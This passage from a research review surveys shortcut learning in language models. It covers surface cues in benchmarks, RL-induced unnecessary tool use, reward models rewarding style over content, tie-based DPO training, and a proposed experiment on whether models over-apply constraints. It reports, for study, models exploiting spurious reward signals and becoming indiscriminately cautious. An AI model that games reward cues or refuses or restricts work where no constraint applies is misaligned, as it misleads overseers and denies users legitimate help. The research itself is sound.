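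On a second test, CounterBench, the commercial models scored 49% to 52%, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. Evidently some surface cues work on both tests, so even a fine-tuned model that did well on both might be using a shortcut. A better transfer test would include questions on which those cues point to the wrong answer. CounterBench's answer key is also worth checking, since a classifier that does no causal reasoning scored far higher than every commercial model.

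Sometimes training mainly makes a model familiar with a type of task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the original by 27 points on average. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to adapt the models to the task before testing them.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

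Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a model can pick up pointless habits as long as they don't make the answer wrong too often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues created such a habit on purpose in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. In one run, they began every factual question with a made-up source label that mentioned a web index. They then put the same label on maths problems, where a web search doesn't help.

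On school maths problems, adding the label raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. That is an increase of 39 percentage points, or about 45 times as many searches, though the paper's abstract gives it as "up to 39%". For a model trained without the label, the rates with and without it differed by 1.4 points. The useless searches had little effect on accuracy in this run. In another run, where the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags, accuracy on the same problems was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it.

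Yang and colleagues found that these shortcuts formed only for a tool the model had learned to use reliably. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths hardly improved. Attaching programming-related labels to the maths problems led to little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. But this compares one learned tool with one unlearned tool, with a single training run for each cue, so another difference between searching and coding could be responsible. A more convincing test would follow one tool through training and check whether the cue starts to work as the model gets better at using that tool.

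The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the programming labels marked the factual questions instead, they predicted the need to search as well as the web-index label had, but they raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened an association the model already had, between mentions of a web index and searching, more than it taught an arbitrary new one.

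To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary call. The cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less. They report this result for maths problems, on which a model that never searches does well. A matching test would check whether the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

A badly aimed penalty can make a model apply a rule too broadly. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five banned ingredients out of its recipes. One version's reward penalised the ingredients' names wherever they appeared. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but the model learned to suppress the words regardless of context, and its score on a check of retained knowledge fell from 93% to 14%. This resembles over-activation, since the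 model applied a rule about its own recipes to other contexts.

### Keeping surface cues out of preference training

Many developers train chat models with a reward model, which scores each answer. To build one, they show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to score the preferred answers higher. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting.

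Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of pairs where this seems to be happening:

1. Before training, a program rewrites each preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness or tone, while keeping the content.
2. During training, the reward model scores the original, the rewritten versions and the rejected answer.
3. The pair's sensitivity is the average change in the preferred answer's lead, plus an extra amount for rewritten versions that lose to the rejected answer.
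4. The pair's weight is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2 with its bullet points and by 0.7 without them. The difference is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much at that step.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each hard pair has the more attractive style. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to performing at chance. Scores on the easy pairs barely changed.

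The weights need to be updated as the reward model learns. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than without the method. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also warns that reducing the weight of suspect examples can destabilise training and discard useful information. Liu and colleagues did not train a chat model with their reward models, so the effect on a chat model's answers is unknown.

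Reducing a pair's weight weakens a misleading signal, but it doesn't teach the model that style is irrelevant. Ties teach this more directly. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a surface cue, with each equally likely to be labelled the winner. Researchers can add ties to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO implicitly scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, and ties push the model to give both answers the same score.

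In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work out which ties help most. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the model's implicit scores for the two answers. The value of tanh(*m*/2) is 0 when the model already treats the answers equally, about 0.24 when *m* is 0.5, and about 0.76 when *m* is 2. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best low-compute strategy is to pick the ties with the largest difference, which requires only running the model on them.

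They tested this strategy on Llama-3.2-1B with a choice between two hotels. Only price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other features, such as the age of the building, went with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties and 74.6% after training with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the model had to prefer safe answers regardless of how many emojis they contained, the scores were 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively. The experiment shows that selecting ties is worthwhile when researchers know the cue and can edit it cleanly, but ordinary preference data may contain many cues that nobody has identified.

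### Predicting when mitigation will help

Knowing in advance which cues are worth treating would save effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, proposes a test based on linear probes. One probe reads the correct label from the model's activations and another reads the cue. The absolute cosine similarity between the probes' directions measures how closely the model's representations of the label and the cue align. Singh then penalizes this alignment during training.

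The experiments used two models with about a billion parameters each and three cues: capital letters in negative film reviews, a speaker label at the start of each review, and word overlap in inference items. Each cue matched the label in 99% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy on test items where the cue no longer helped.

| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | Alignment penalty | Just Train Twice |
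|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty did not help with speaker labels. After ordinary training, their alignment with the correct label was below 0.01, compared with 0.23 to 0.28 for capitals. Singh concludes that mitigation helps only when the model's representations of the cue and the task overlap, which makes sense for a penalty designed to separate them.

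The numbers need replication, however, because all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence across different models and cues. The alignment measure also separates the cases less clearly than the conclusion implies. In the runs that tracked alignment during training, Llama's values ranged from roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for both speaker labels and word overlap, yet the penalty helped only with word overlap.

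Just Train Twice, the method in the last column, trains a model once, then trains again with each training example the model got wrong counted five times. Llama made only seven errors on 10,000 training examples in the first round when capitals were the cue, so there was almost nothing to emphasise in the second.

### The missing experiment on constraint pairs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a large chat model on everyday requests with and without a situational constraint. In August, Li and colleagues wrote in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were still untested as remedies for hidden constraints. Companies may have tried such training without publishing the results.

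Li and colleagues predict that training will fail if it only changes what the model writes in its reasoning, because the model will then mention the constraint whether or not it applies. They base this on a test of four instructions in ten models, in which each instruction widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by 42 to 48 points on average. In their later CORE-100 trial, graded by a program, similar instructions mostly made a difference of only a few points. Much of the earlier effect may therefore come from using a language model as the grader, which makes the prediction less certain.

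The closest existing studies train models on related conflicts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) uses prompts that contradict what a model remembers, but the prompts state the deciding fact, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *FINER* (2026) trains vision-language models on questions that contain a false detail. It also uses six general tests to check whether this training made the models reject too many questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on these tests went from 69.8 to 70.1, which is reassuring, but matched questions with the detail corrected would be a more sensitive check.

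A useful experiment on constraints could train three copies of an open model with room to improve, such as Qwen3-32B. One copy would train only on requests where a constraint applies, and another on minimal pairs. The third would train on ordinary advice questions in the same format, to measure the effect of familiarity. All three training sets should be the same size and exclude presence constraints, reserving them for the test.

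| Result on the unseen presence constraints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A copy chooses the constraint-respecting action more often whether or not the constraint applies | It learned to be cautious |
| The copy trained on pairs improves on the constraint types it trained on, but not on presence | It learned those types only |
| The copy trained on ordinary questions gains as much selectivity as the one trained on pairs | Familiarity with the format explains the gain |
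| Only the copy trained on pairs becomes more selective | It learned to check whether a constraint applies |

CORE-100 has only 16 presence scenarios, so the margin of error on them would be about 2.5 times as large as on the full set. The experiment would need perhaps 100 new presence scenarios, with people checking the answers. A random forest trained on the wording of the same pairs should do no better than chance on these scenarios. If it did better, the chat model could be using the same surface cues.

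Repeating Li and colleagues' distance test on the trained copies, with coffee-shop trips for comparison, would then show whether the constraint now decides the answer or still only shifts a preference that depends on distance.
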